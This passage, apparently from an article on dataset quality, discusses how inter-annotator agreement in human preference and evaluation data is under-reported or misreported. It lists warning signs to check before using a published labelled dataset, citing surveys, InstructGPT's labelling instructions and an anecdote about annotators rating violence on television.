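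Their own paper shows how easy it is to misreport agreement. In the methods section, their annotators agreed on 81% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. In the sample paragraph they offer other researchers as a template, the figures for the same kind of question are 73% and 0.54.

Older surveys found less disclosure. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites a review of 135 papers, 18% of which analysed agreement. *LongEval* (2023) found an agreement figure in 12 of 44 papers on summarising long texts. Only 2 of the 44 released their raw human judgments, a practice that Mei and colleagues' 20 criteria don't cover. The surveys covered different kinds of papers, so disclosure may not have improved. They all concern evaluations of models, so the rates for preference datasets used in training could differ.

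### Warning signs in a published dataset

Each of these is a reason to ask the developer questions before using the data:

- Each item has a single label, and the documentation doesn't say how many people gave one.
- The only agreement figure comes from after filtering, which can make even random labels look reliable.
- The developer collected far more labels than it published and doesn't account for the rest.
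- No item is a tie or marked as ambiguous, although the questions are matters of taste. The form probably didn't offer either option.
- The removed items come mostly from one topic, language or vendor.
- The instructions don't say whose standard applies. Coyne gives the example of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, whose annotators had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". They could have taken that to mean company policy, community standards or their own opinion.
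- The developer selected annotators for agreeing with its staff but presents the labels as the public's preferences. OpenAI also screened for agreement with its researchers, but said openly that it was aligning InstructGPT to their preferences.
- Agreement is high and the labels look absurd. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the story of a university team that worked hard to make its annotators agree on how violent television programmes were. *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.
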